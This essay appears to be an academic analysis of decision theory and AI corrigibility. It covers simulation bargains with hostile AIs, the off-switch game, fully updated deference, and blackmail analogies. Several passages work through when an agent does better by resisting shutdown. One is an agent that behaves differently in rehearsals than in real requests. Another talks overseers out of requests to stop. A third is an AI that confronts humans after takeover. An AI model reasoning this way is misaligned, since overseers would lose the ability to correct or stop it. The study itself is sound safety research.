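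Soares also distinguishes between how people choose among AIs and how their decision about a particular AI depends on its behavior. People shown a range of possible AIs might well approve of the safe ones more often than the dangerous ones. But a particular AI's incentive depends on whether people would have decided differently about it, with its code as it is, if it had been going to act differently. Suppose half of all resisters are clumsy, with a 0.3 chance of release, and half are skilled, with a 0.9 chance. Resisters as a group then have the 0.6 chance used above. A skilled agent has a 0.9 chance whichever policy it follows, so its sensitivity is zero, even though an overseer looking at the records might think the screening provides a good incentive.

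Commercial pressure could also remove the AI's reason to accept shutdown. Soares expects that a bureaucratic process would make the real decision and would release the AI because competitors are close behind. If overseers release every AI, an AI gains nothing in other branches by accepting shutdown in one, however well the overseers understand it.

His last point is that anybody who understood an AI's mind well enough to bargain with it could use the same skill to build an AI that needed no bargain. This seems too strong for shutdown. People bargaining for half the universe must check that the AI understands what they want built and will still build it long after it has become more capable than they are. The hospital needs to know whether the agent will stop when somebody asks, and it can ask many times before release. But a policy can respond differently to different observations. An agent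 that can tell a rehearsal from a real request can accept shutdown in one and resist it in the other, so a thousand successful rehearsals would be little evidence of how it will respond to a real request.

### Payment from branches where humans succeed

Gains could also come from much more distant branches. Suppose an AI has escaped human control and nobody in its branch can reward or punish it. In another branch, humans may have built a safe AI instead and acquired enormous resources. If those humans would reward an AI for treating humans well, an AI that chooses policies across branches might treat humans well even in the branch where it escaped control.

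The earliest version Matolcsi knows of came from Rolf Nelson, who posted it to the SL4 message board in 2007. Nelson proposed that people commit to simulating hostile AIs in the future, so that a real one would be unsure whether its own world was a simulation and would have a reason not to destroy the Earth. Nick Bostrom also describes the idea briefly in his book *Superintelligence*, where he calls it "anthropic capture". Matolcsi wrote his post because he thought critics had answered only weaker versions of the idea.

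His proposal asks the AI to spare humanity, not to shut down, and an AI that accepts his terms goes on to take over the rest of the reachable universe. Applying the proposal to shutdown therefore takes a further step, because what the AI would give up is very different.

Under the proposal, humans who succeed would spend a small part of their resources simulating many societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations would have to be good enough to fool a young AI that is just able to take over its world. When an AI takes over a simulated world, the humans would check whether it prevents anyone from building other dangerous AIs, otherwise leaves people unharmed, and alters its own code so that it will let humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must alter its code before it becomes capable of working out whether it is in a simulation. If it meets all these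 conditions, the humans would reveal themselves and give it 10 planets in the real universe. If it harms people, or starts testing whether its world is real before altering itself, it would get at most a server to run on.

An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible then has a simple calculation to make. If its world is real, sparing humanity costs it 1 planet. If its world is a simulation of this kind, sparing humanity gains it 10. Matolcsi considers the simulation more likely than not, but his figures don't require that. If *σ* is the probability of being in such a simulation, the AI does better to comply when

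10*σ* > 1 − *σ*,

that is, when *σ* is more than 1/11, or about 9%. At *σ* = 0.5, complying is worth 4.5 planets more than refusing.

An AI could accept this offer without choosing policies at all. A CDT agent that doesn't know whether it is in a simulation can do the same calculation, because for all it knows the humans are watching and will reward it. Once the CDT agent learns that its world is real, it has no further reason to leave the Earth alone, which is why Matolcsi wants the alteration to happen before the AI learns this. A UDT agent would still spare humanity after learning it, because it still gives the planets that a simulated AI would receive their original weight.

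Soares argued that the simulations contribute nothing if the AI cares about the world outside them. Such an AI considers what share of all the branches it can fill with paperclips, which depends on how much the successful humans give it. Matolcsi largely agreed, saying that for an AI that maximises expected utility, receiving 10 planets in each of a million simulations is equivalent to a single accurate prediction and 10 million planets.

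Let *w* be the prior probability that humans succeed, and suppose that when they do, they run *N* simulations and reward the AI with 10 planets in each. The policy of sparing humanity is better if 10*Nw* > 1 − *w*. If humans have a 1% chance of success, one simulation is too few, but ten are just enough. An AI that starts by estimating the odds that it is in a simulation arrives at the same condition, because those odds are *Nw* to 1 − *w*. More simulations help because each one brings another 10 planets. Matolcsi would still run them because he doubts that the first AI to take over will necessarily reason like an ideal UDT agent.

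### Terms for AIs with bounded goals

A paperclip maximiser always has a use for another planet. Matolcsi thinks humans could get much better terms from an AI that wanted only to survive, to protect its reward signal or to finish some difficult but limited task. Such an AI gains almost nothing from the last planet, or even from the last galaxy, but it has a great deal to lose if it is in a simulation and the humans turn it off. He would offer it these terms:

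| What the AI does after taking over | Its chance of surviving or finishing its task, if simulated |
|---|---|
| Hands power to a successor that shares human aims but protects the original AI | 100% |
| Keeps power but leaves humans safe and free on Earth | 50% |
| Harms humans unnecessarily | At most 25% |

In the real world, an AI that handed over power would run some risk, *e*, that the successor failed to protect it. Suppose the AI would be sure to survive if it kept power. Handing over power is then better for the AI than merely sparing humanity when 0.5*σ* > (1 − *σ*)*e*. With *σ* at 0.1, it should hand over power if the risk is below about 5.6%. So an AI that thinks it is probably in the real world could still have good reason to give up power.

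Ryan Greenblatt objected in a comment that other civilisations could make similar offers to such an AI, so humans would be bidding against them for its resources with no special claim. Matolcsi accepted that this made the more generous bargain less likely to work, but still gave it some chance. The objection is weaker against the request that an AI leave one planet alone, because few other bidders would care about Earth in particular.

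### The chance that humans succeed

Soares's main objection concerned the size of *w*. The difficulty of the problem and the competence of the people working on it may already settle whether humans build a safe AI. If so, nearly all the branches that split off from the present go the same way, and a 20% estimate of success expresses uncertainty about which way that is, rather than the fraction of branches that go well.

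If nearly all branches go badly, the few where humans survive may be too rare to trade for anything in the others. Soares imagined that humans are 75 quantum coincidences away from success, each with a 50% chance. The surviving branches would then have a combined weight of 1 in 2<sup>75</sup>, or about 1 in 4 × 10<sup>22</sup>. He reckoned that people in those branches would struggle to get even one star for the others if they offered all their matter in exchange.

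Matolcsi answered that a civilisation that split from ours 200 years ago could also provide the compensation, if it was similar enough that his writing the proposal was evidence that somebody there would think of it too. Soares replied that earlier splits leave more survivors, but those survivors have far more lost populations to save and less reason to care about any particular one.

Greenblatt then argued against the figure of 75 by pointing to Soares's career. Small quantum events some decades ago could have led to a different person being born in Soares's place. Suppose Soares's existence lowers the risk of an AI takeover by only 1 in 10 billion. Then such events can change the risk by about that much, which is vastly more than 1 in 2<sup>75</sup>. If nothing could change the outcome by that much, it would be hard to see why Soares worked on AI safety rather than malaria. Soares explained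 that he had offered 75 as the point at which survivors could no longer spare a star, not as an estimate. He thought 75 well-chosen coincidences would very likely be enough starting from 50 years ago. Starting from 2024, in a world that was already doomed, his best guess was that they would not be enough, though he had not worked it out in detail.

Another commenter pointed out that an agent choosing from its prior might not use the weights of the quantum branches. If its prior leaves open how difficult it is to build a safe AI, it can assign human success a probability of around 15% or 20%, regardless of how the branches are distributed. If its prior already includes the answer, it may have to use a number like Soares's. UDT doesn't settle how much of what it has worked out an agent should ignore, which Demski and Garrabrant list as an open problem. Here, that choice changes the probability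 of human success by about twenty orders of magnitude.

Greenblatt and Soares disagreed about the same thing when they discussed insurance. Greenblatt imagined three planets, each with an independent 50% chance of losing control to an AI. Before they know how they will fare, the inhabitants would like to agree that any planet that keeps control will pay the AIs on the others not to kill everyone. The agreement would raise each population's chance of survival from 50% to 87.5%, because it would die only if all three planets lost control.

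Soares compared this agreement to selling cancer insurance to a lifelong smoker who already has a visible tumour. With a little more thought, competent civilisations could tell that they were competent, and they would then have no reason to join. Greenblatt answered that this was counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi in place of the coin. The agent could look up the digit, but it would have wanted to make the deal before doing so. Soares distrusted any deal that becomes void when somebody thinks about it too hard. He also suspected that civilisations would tend to fail together, which would make the insurance much less valuable. If the three planets in the example always succeeded or failed together, the agreement would leave each population's chance of survival at 50%.

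### What the AI wants and whether humans would pay

Even if enough humans succeed, they have to offer the AI something it values. Soares pointed out that hostile AIs might want different things, such as paperclips or giant gold obelisks, and that the survivors would have a hard time working out which kind had killed people elsewhere. Matolcsi replied that the humans running a simulation need only reward the AI they are simulating. A real AI that wants obelisks has a reason to comply as long as it can't rule out being in a simulation whose owners would reward it with obelisks. The survivors could also choose which AIs to simulate by sampling at random from the kinds humans tend to create, so that each kind would be about as common among simulated AIs as among real ones.

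Soares at first thought this would fail because the survivors could not sample AIs accurately enough. He compared the task to reconstructing the earlier state of a gas that had long since spread through its container. Plausible arrangements are easy to produce, but hardly any would lead back to the gas in one corner. Similarly, he thought the survivors would give nearly all their planets to AIs that did not exist in any other branch.

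Soares withdrew this argument after a private discussion that began over the terms of a bet. Matolcsi had convinced him that an AI should accept the offer if it cannot tell a simulated case from a real one and the two kinds of AI want similar things. The simulators could wait for a nearby species to build a hostile AI and use that as their sample. Soares still thought the scheme reduced to a simpler possibility, in which an AI keeps copies of its creators and sells them to passing aliens. He expected the results to be strange and not necessarily pleasant for the people involved.

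The humans also have to be willing to keep their side of the bargain, even though by then they are already safe and gain nothing in their own branch by doing so. They are in the same position as the person whom Omega asks for $100, and so is the AI that spares humanity after learning that its world is real. The proposal therefore needs both the humans and the AI to keep a bargain that benefits only counterfactual versions of themselves or of other people.

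Soares doubted that the humans would want to give up resources to save people in another branch. He guessed that one big universe is more than twice as much fun as two small ones, so the resources would do more good in their own branch. Matolcsi found this baffling. He said many people would obviously give up a few distant planets to save the Earth in a branch where things had gone wrong, and a small minority of them could provide enough. Some commenters thought that a promise made now could not bind people millions of years later, who might regard it as an adult regards a childhood vow to spend a fortune on comic books. Matolcsi ended with a weaker promise, to support the scheme and contribute to it if no serious new objection had appeared.

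As one commenter noted, the bargain can still work if the AI doubts that humans will keep their promise. If the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that they will hand over the promised 10 planets, it does better to comply when *σ* is above 1/6, compared with 1/11 if it is certain they will. The threshold stays low because the AI gives up little by complying, relative to what it is promised.

### What shutdown would cost

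Humans would need to give the AI little in return because Matolcsi asks so little of it. He admits that the AI may lose more than one planet by sparing humanity, since it might have to delay its expansion into space to avoid ruining the Earth. Using a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord, he estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one hundred-millionth of the reachable universe, even if there are rival aliens. He thinks humans could easily set aside one ten-millionth of their resources to compensate the AI. If successful humans control as much as a successful AI, that is enough compensation as long as *w* is above 1/11.

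An AI that accepted shutdown after a takeover would give up the whole reachable universe. If its utility rises in proportion to its resources, humans would have to give it (1 − *w*)/*w* universes in the branches where they succeed, where *w* is the weight on those branches. If *w* is 0.2, that is four universes, and humans have only one. If *w* is 0.5, they would have to give up everything they have, and even if *w* is 0.9, they would have to give up a ninth of it. Soares had said that simulations could not persuade an AI to give up half the universe if humans gave the simulated copies less than half. Matolcsi agreed, and asked for one planet for that reason.

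An AI with a bounded goal can lose only so much, but it may still lose everything it cares about if it is shut down. Suppose an AI wants only to survive, and that in a simulation humans would guarantee its survival if it accepted shutdown and give it a 25% chance if it refused. In the real world, accepting shutdown would end it permanently and refusing would guarantee its survival. Accepting is then better only if *σ*, the probability that it is in the simulation, is above 4/7, or about 57%. An AI that cares about finishing a task may have much less to lose, because somebody else might finish the task after it is shut down.

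These figures all concern an AI that has already taken over. An agent that receives a shutdown request while humans are still in control gives up only its chance of taking over. If resisting would give it one chance in a million of gaining the universe, complying loses it a millionth of a universe in expectation. Matolcsi adds a rule for a similar case so that his scheme doesn't reward only AIs that take over. If a highly capable AI in a simulation chooses not to scheme and lets humans train it to share their aims, the humans will keep a copy from before the training changed its values. They will later revive that copy outside the simulation and reward it at least as well as an AI that took over and then handed power to a successor with human aims.

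Humans could make the same offer in the real world to an agent that accepts shutdown. If the agent thinks humans have a 20% chance of eventual success after it complies, a promise of slightly more than five millionths of the universe would outweigh its one-in-a-million chance of taking everything. The agent would have to trust humans to preserve it and keep their promise. But an agent that chooses act by act could also accept, because the offer does not require it to care about branches it already knows are not its own.

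## Deferring to the button because it carries information about the agent's goal

The agents considered so far mostly knew what they wanted, so they lost something by accepting shutdown, and somebody had to compensate for that loss in another branch. If an agent is unsure of its own goal, a request to stop may show it that its planned action isn't worth taking, in which case it loses nothing by stopping.

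Suppose the stockroom agent wants whatever the hospital staff want, without knowing exactly what that is. It is thinking of clearing out a shelf of old supplies. With probability 0.6 the staff would like the shelf cleared, which makes clearing it worth 10. With probability 0.4 they still need the supplies, which makes clearing it worth −20. The staff know which is true. The agent has three options:

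- Clear the shelf without asking: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Propose clearing the shelf and let the staff stop it: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

This is a small case of the game that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the act and wait while a human decides whether to press the off switch. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility, which it doesn't know. If the human allows an act exactly when it is worth at least 0 to her, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act could turn out either good or bad. In the stockroom, waiting beats acting by 8, the expected harm it avoids, and beats switching off by 6, the expected benefit it keeps.

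Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value. The robot learns from the human's decision whether the act is worth more than nothing, which is useful even when the robot is already confident. If the probability that the staff want the shelf cleared were 0.99, acting would be worth 9.7 and waiting for their decision would be worth 9.9.

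The argument works only if the press depends on the value of the act. If the staff pressed the switch 40% of the time at random, waiting would be worth 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2, and the agent would do better to switch itself off. For an agent that takes its goal as given, every press is like a random one, because it stops the work without giving any information about whether the work was worth doing.

Real overseers fall somewhere between these cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who makes mistakes, mostly about acts that matter little to her, and suppose that the robot's belief about the act's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is then

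Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(*C*).

Here π is the probability that the human allows an act, as a function of the act's value, and π′ is the slope of that function. *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very unsure and the human's choices track the value of the act closely. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler has poor judgement, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

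A robot with no doubt (zero variance) will wait only for a human who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that uncertainty is necessary for deference when the human is boundedly rational. But making the robot as unsure as possible would make it bad at choosing what to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had.

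Even with a perfectly rational human, the AI may not always defer if the two know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models a human and an AI that each have private information, and finds that the best joint strategy sometimes has the AI avoid shutdown. Letting them exchange a limited number of messages never lowers their expected payoff, but it can make the AI defer less often.

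### Neth's objection

The philosopher Sven Neth thinks the original result depends on assumptions that real agents won't meet. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), he imagines an AI assistant called Rob deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right, because Rob then avoids booking in the 10% of cases when she doesn't want the hotel. But Alice might mishear the question, lie, or be mistaken about what she wants. If her answer misrepresents her preference with probability *e*, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*e*, which is less than 40 once *e* passes about 1.2%.

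How much error it takes depends heavily on the agent's confidence. In the stockroom, deferring to staff who err with probability *e* is worth 6 − 14*e*, so it remains the best option unless they are wrong about 43% of the time. With other starting probabilities the same calculation gives:

| Probability that clearing the shelf is good | Act without asking | Defer to staff who never err | Error rate at which deferring stops being best |
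|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

Neth points out that an agent that asks and then makes up its own mind is not deferring. With *e* at 2%, Rob would book the hotel whatever answer it heard, so listening would not change its expected utility, but deferring would lower it by about 0.3. The theorem about free information supports listening but not obeying. This matters because the game was meant to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly. If the agent's obedience depends on its initial confidence, they have to get its prior right instead, and Neth sees no reason to think that is easier.

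Neth also doubts that an AI would always want to listen. The theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its probabilities correctly. Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes sometimes prefer to avoid free information because it might mislead them. Some agents with imprecise probabilities also prefer to avoid it at times. And correct updating is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should give some probability to updating incorrectly, which is enough to make it avoid free information in some situations.

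On this second point, choosing a policy in advance helps. An agent that is about to receive free information can still choose a policy that ignores it, so the information adds options without removing any. The best available policy therefore can't get worse, even when judged by a rule that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. This extension of Neth's discussion holds only if nobody else reacts to what the agent learns. It doesn't help an agent that doubts whether it will follow the policy it picked, and it doesn't address misleading answers.

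### Fully updated deference

The off-switch game ends after one decision, and the human is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, turns this possibility into a general objection. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as a reply from MIRI, Yudkowsky's organisation, to Stuart Russell's Berkeley research group, where the game originated.

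In the article's example, an AI believes that one of three utility functions is right and that humans know which. It has started to pursue the first when it sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It concludes that the first is wrong and gives each of the other two a probability of one half. The AI could now pursue a compromise between them, or shut down and let the humans pursue something close to the right one. Suppose, for illustration, that the compromise would score 40 out of 100 on either function and the humans would score 60 on the right one. The AI then prefers to shut down, even though it could do better than the humans if it knew which function was right.

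But the AI could also avoid shutdown, study the humans until it knows which utility function is right, and then pursue that one itself. If this would achieve 95, it is better than the 60 from shutting down. Arbital argues that an AI that can foresee learning the right utility function already has a reason to stay switched on.

The scheme still fails if the AI can never learn which utility function is right. The AI deferred to humans because it thought their behaviour depended on the right utility function, but in that case it can learn about that function by watching them. If their behaviour reveals nothing about it, the AI has no reason to defer. Arbital's *Moral uncertainty* gives the example of an agent whose goal depends on a coin tossed inside a sealed box that explosives then destroy. Because the agent can never find out how the coin fell, it acts as if it had the fixed utility function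 0.5*U*₁ + 0.5*U*₂.

An AI that stops deferring because it has correctly worked out what humans want would do little harm, but it might instead become confident about the wrong goal. Arbital reported in 2017 that nobody had found a way to specify an uncertain goal that would reliably lead an AI to the right answer, and anyone who could do so would have much less need of an off switch. Carey and Everitt (2023) similarly argue in *Human Control* that assistants that learn human values may ignore instructions if they start from an inaccurate prior.

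### Whether choosing the policy in advance preserves deference

An agent that chose its policy while unsure might keep deferring after its doubts are gone, depending on what the policy can take into account. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game (2017)*, Nature draws the value of the act before the robot moves, so each possible value is a branch in the sense used here.

Let the staff err 10% of the time in either direction. If the agent learns nothing beyond their answer, a press leaves only a one in seven chance that clearing the shelf would be good, and carrying on would be worth about −15.7. Obeying is then best both before and after the press, so policy choice makes no difference. Suppose instead that the agent can check the supply records after the staff have answered and find out for certain what clearing the shelf is worth. Judged before any of this happens, the main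 policies are worth:

- Always do what the staff decide: 0.54 × 10 + 0.04 × (−20) = 4.6
- Obey every press, but don't clear the shelf if the records show the staff were wrong to allow it: 0.54 × 10 = 5.4
- Follow the records whatever the staff decide: 0.6 × 10 = 6

The best policy includes overriding the staff from the start, and an agent that chose act by act would override them in the same cases. More than half of the gain over simple deference comes from refusing to do harmful things the staff had allowed, which most overseers would welcome. Defying a press adds only 0.6, so the agent would leave the switch alone if it lost more than that by keeping the ability to defy a press.

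The gain is so small because the staff are usually right and the agent is considering a single act. In Arbital's example, the AI gains by staying on even if the humans never make mistakes, because it would pursue their goal better than they would.

Carey and Everitt call an agent *obedient* if it shuts down whenever somebody asks, and *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever carrying on would be worse than stopping. A chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what it is told can be shutdown aligned if it has worked out what the user needs. The policy of following the records aims at shutdown alignment and gives up obedience.

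Choosing in advance can preserve deference in one case, when the agent's prior includes doubt about its later reasoning. Suppose the agent's check of the records will mislead it 20% of the time, independently of the staff's mistakes. If the check favours clearing the shelf and the staff press the switch, the probability that the shelf is worth clearing is 0.4, and the expected value of clearing it is −8. Always deferring is then the best policy. An agent that chooses act by act will also defer if it remembers how unreliable its checks are. But if the check leaves it wrongly convinced that it can't be mistaken, it will clear the shelf anyway, while an agent that keeps to its original policy will still defer.

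With these numbers, the agent should obey a press that its check contradicts only if its prior puts its own error rate above about 7.7%. Arbital similarly calls for an AI that believes its reasoning about its goal may go wrong however much evidence it gathers. Getting the strength of that belief right in the prior is difficult. If designers install too little doubt, the agent will keep overriding its overseers based on a judgement it made before it met them.

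### Goals that differ between branches

In the stockroom, the value of clearing the shelf varied across branches, but the agent counted each value only in the branch where it applied. An agent that chooses policies and has this kind of goal responds to evidence in the ordinary way. Problems arise when what counts as success in one branch also depends on goals that the overseers hold only in another.

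Suppose overseers will name one of two goals, each with probability one half. In the branch where they name goal 1, the agent can turn a unit of resource into 1 unit of goal 1 or 3 units of goal 2. What should it do after they name goal 1? An agent that keeps its prior weights on both goals calculates:

- Pursue goal 1: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- Pursue goal 2: 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

The agent pursues goal 2 even though it understands the correction, because the correction doesn't alter the weights it uses to judge policies. An agent whose utility counts only the goal that overseers name in each branch gets 1 from pursuing goal 1 here and 0 from pursuing goal 2, so it obeys. Both agents may follow UDT with the same prior, but they differ in what they count as success.

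The forum essay *Geometric UDT* illustrates the same contrast with an AI that must learn whether humans value puppies or rainbows. The two possibilities are equally likely. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If each goal matters only in its own world, making whatever humans value is worth 95 on average, while always making rainbows is worth 50. An updateless AI therefore learns human values and acts on them. If the humans in each world also care about their own goal in the other world, always making rainbows is worth 100, while learning is still worth 95. The AI then makes rainbows even when it can see that humans want puppies.

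The essay calls goals of this second kind "nosy neighbors". Designers could try to leave them out of the prior, but human values may well be nosy, since someone who cares about suffering may also care about it in a simulation of another branch. One reader commented that always making rainbows was correct if both possible goals really did apply equally in either world. The essay's author replied that this would be an avoidable catastrophe for humans who turned out to love puppies. Another reader suggested telling the AI to match the values it observes in its own branch, which amounts to counting only the goal that overseers name there.

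*Geometric UDT* instead treats the choice of policy as a bargain between the possible goals. If there is no agreement, the AI falls back on what an ordinary agent would do after learning which goal was right. The AI chooses the policy that maximises the product of the goals' gains over that fallback, so it can't sacrifice one goal entirely for another. In the example, it can't make only rainbows, because that would leave the puppy goal worse off than under the fallback.

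But bargaining doesn't guarantee obedience. Suppose the branch where overseers name goal 2 is the mirror image of the other, so that a unit of resource makes 1 unit of goal 2 or 3 of goal 1. If both goals are nosy, obeying in both branches produces 1 unit of each, and disobeying in both produces 3 of each. Both goals do better when the agent disobeys, so under the bargain the agent does the opposite of what its overseers ask in both branches.

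### A coalition of possible selves

A contributor to online discussions of UDT describes a corrigible updateless agent as one that learns its goal from the world, and especially from its overseers. An ordinary optimiser has a built-in goal that stays the same whatever it learns. As the corrigible agent learns more, it becomes one of several more specialised versions of itself. The version that has heard the overseers name goal 1 has a different goal from the version that has heard them name goal 2.

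An updateless agent of this kind must choose one policy for versions of itself that want different things. On this account, it works out a bargain among them, and the versions that follow the bargain form a coalition. A version leaves the coalition when it stops deferring to its less informed predecessor and acts on what it now knows. The account treats leaving as a natural limit on how updateless the agent is.

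In the mirror-image example, the two versions in the coalition face a prisoner's dilemma if both care about their goals in every branch. If both keep to the exchange, each gets 3. If both leave, each gets 1. If only one leaves, it gets 4 (1 in its own branch and 3 from the other), and the version that stays gets nothing. An agent that reasons as FDT does about a twin would keep to the exchange, so both versions would disobey their overseers. If each version cares only about its own branch, it has no reason to stay, and it obeys.

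Leaving the coalition therefore makes this agent more obedient. It has the opposite effect on an agent with a fixed goal that accepts shutdown for the sake of gains in other branches, since that agent would resist if it cared only about its own branch. In both cases, whether overseers should hope the agent leaves the coalition depends on what the agent would do under the policy when they press the button.

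The figures also assume a common scale for the two goals, which the coalition account doesn't provide. If a unit of goal 2 counted for a quarter as much as a unit of goal 1, an agent that kept its prior weights would get 0.5 from goal 1 and 0.375 from goal 2 in the original example, and it would obey. Whoever sets the relative scale of the goals may therefore decide whether the agent accepts correction.

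### Applying both formulations to a shutdown request

Suppose goal 1 is for the agent to stop and goal 2 is for it to carry on working, so a shutdown request indicates goal 1. As before, stopping is worth 1 under goal 1 and carrying on is worth 3 under goal 2. An agent that keeps its prior weights of one half each values stopping at 0.5 and carrying on at 1.5, so it carries on. It would stop only if its prior gave goal 1 more than three quarters of the weight.

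If the weight on each goal is the probability that overseers will name it, rare requests count for less. When a request to stop has a probability of 0.3, stopping is worth 0.3 and carrying on is worth 2.1. For the agents with fixed goals in the earlier bargains, rare requests instead lowered the expected loss from an accepting policy, which made the policy easier to justify.

An agent that counts only the goal named in its own branch stops when asked, because continuing has no value to it. Unlike an agent that accepts shutdown in exchange for something, it doesn't need overseers to predict its policy or reward it in other branches. It also avoids the problem of fully updated deference, as long as the request itself defines its goal. If the request is only evidence of what overseers want, further evidence can outweigh it, and the agent may override the request.

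Defining the goal by the request gives the agent a reason to influence what overseers ask for. The agent gets 3 if they let it work and 1 if they ask it to stop, so at even odds it expects 2. If it could talk them out of most requests to stop, reducing the probability of one to 0.1, it would expect 2.8. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) discusses this problem for agents that learn their values and can gain by steering what they learn. Such an agent meets Thornley's first condition, because it shuts down when somebody presses the button, but it fails the second, because it has a reason to prevent the press. Making the two branches equally valuable would remove that reason, but that requires setting the agent's preferences about shutdown directly instead of leaving it to learn them.

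## The case that policy choice strengthens resistance

An agent can make shutdown requests rarer by talking overseers out of them or by having a reputation for fighting every one. In the earlier bargains, overseers asked accepters and resisters to stop equally often, so an agent had reason to resist only if resisting benefited it once a request came. But if overseers don't ask resisters to stop, resisting can be the better policy even for an agent that would lose more by fighting a request than by obeying it. This argument comes from work on blackmail.

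### Counterfactual blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI that has made a fortune on the stock market. An honest researcher gets hold of its source code and can predict exactly what it will do. The researcher has also written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost the researcher and the AI at least $150 million each. Once deployed, the virus stays dormant for a day, then activates unless the AI pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher won't deploy the virus unless quite sure that the AI will pay.

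Suppose the researcher has deployed the virus and the demand arrives. An AI that chooses act by act can lose $100 million by paying or at least $150 million by refusing, so it pays. The researcher could see this in the code and deployed the virus for that reason. An AI that chooses a policy compares its options from before the researcher's decision:

- Pay when blackmailed: the researcher deploys the virus, and the AI loses $100 million.
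- Refuse when blackmailed: the researcher doesn't deploy the virus, and the AI loses nothing.

The policy-chooser therefore refuses, and nobody blackmails it. This works only because the researcher checks what the AI would do. Suppose the researcher always blackmails payers and also blackmails refusers by mistake with probability *e*. If activation costs exactly $150 million, refusing loses $150*e* million on average and paying loses $100 million, so refusing is the better policy as long as *e* is below two thirds. Refusers who are blackmailed by mistake still lose $50 million more than they would have by paying.

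Such an agent has already received the demand when it refuses, but it must act as if refusing could still prevent it. Soares and Fallenstein say that it behaves, in a sense, as if it can't tell whether it is really observing the virus or is only part of the blackmailer's prediction. In a similar case, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent who considers refusing should imagine a world where nobody blackmailed her. They expect some readers to still doubt that anyone should refuse in real life after receiving the letter.

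A CDT agent would pay to make itself a refuser before anybody stole its code, but afterwards it sees no point in doing so. In a variant that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, the researcher already has the AI's original code, and the AI can still alter itself before the researcher decides. The CDT agent reasons that the prediction depends on the old code, which it can no longer affect. If the virus is coming anyway, it would rather be able to pay, and it might even give up $49 million to avoid becoming a refuser. An updateless CDT agent also pays the blackmailer in this variant. A UDT agent refuses because it treats its own choice and the predicted choice as the output of one procedure.

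This variant matters for shutdown because developers usually have a copy of any agent they have built. If they decide how to treat the agent by testing an old copy, an agent that considers only physical effects has no reason to start resisting to deter them.

### Making shutdown requests rarer

Soares and Fallenstein don't apply their blackmail case to shutdown, but the same kind of calculation can favour resistance. Suppose that running is worth 100 to the stockroom agent and shutdown is worth 0. If it resists a request, it always loses the fight, and the fight ruins some of the stock it was looking after, so resisting is worth −20. The overseers press the shutdown button with probability 0.3 if they know the agent will accept, and with probability 0.05 if they know it will resist. The policies are worth:

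- Accept: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70
- Resist: 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−20) = 94

A policy-chooser resists, but an agent that chooses act by act accepts, because it decides only after the overseers have pressed the button, when resisting is worth −20 and accepting is worth 0. In the earlier example about wider access, the UDT agent complied and the act-by-act chooser resisted. The results are reversed here because the overseers treat resisters better, whereas in that example they rewarded acceptance. Favourable treatment here means being left running, which has a probability of 0.7 for an accepter and 0.95 for a resister, so the sensitivity is −0.25.

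*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* says it is a weakness that the act-by-act chooser cannot commit itself in this way, but suggests that some weaknesses of this general kind could help people contain an advanced AI. In the stockroom, the act-by-act chooser stops when asked because it cannot make that commitment.

On one occasion in twenty, the resister has to fight and ends up worse off. Its counterfactual selves gain, because they keep running on occasions when the overseers would have stopped an accepter. But the agent might not go through with the fight. Pruss (2015) points out in *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment* that someone with a policy of refusing blackmail would gain by dropping it once the blackmail came.

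The result depends on how much resistance reduces the chance of a press. If overseers press against a resister with probability *b*, resisting is worth 100 − 120*b*. This is worse than accepting once *b* exceeds 0.25, so overseers can remove the incentive to resist even if they press against resisters slightly less often than against accepters. The threshold falls as conflict becomes worse for the agent, to 0.15 if a conflict is worth −100 and 0.03 if it is worth −900. Resisting is still better, however bad the conflict would be, if overseers are certain never to press against a resister.

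*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) gives a different reason to fight. In its model, an AI earns a reward at every step until humans shut it down, with probability *p* per step. The AI can confront them, giving up *C* in reward, and may end up permanently in control. An AI that never confronts humans can expect about ten steps before shutdown if *p* is 0.1 and about a hundred if *p* is 0.01, so it has more to gain from winning control when *p* is 0.1. An agent that chose act by act could confront humans for this reason. The stockroom agent never wins a fight, so it has a reason to resist only if its policy affects how often overseers press.

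### Threats and presses that are not threats

The blackmailer in Soares and Fallenstein's case has no use for the virus except to get money out of the AI. Schiller argues in *Is that a threat?* that a threat is meant to change the conditions under which someone makes decisions. If the target will refuse whatever happens, a threat made only to influence it is pointless.

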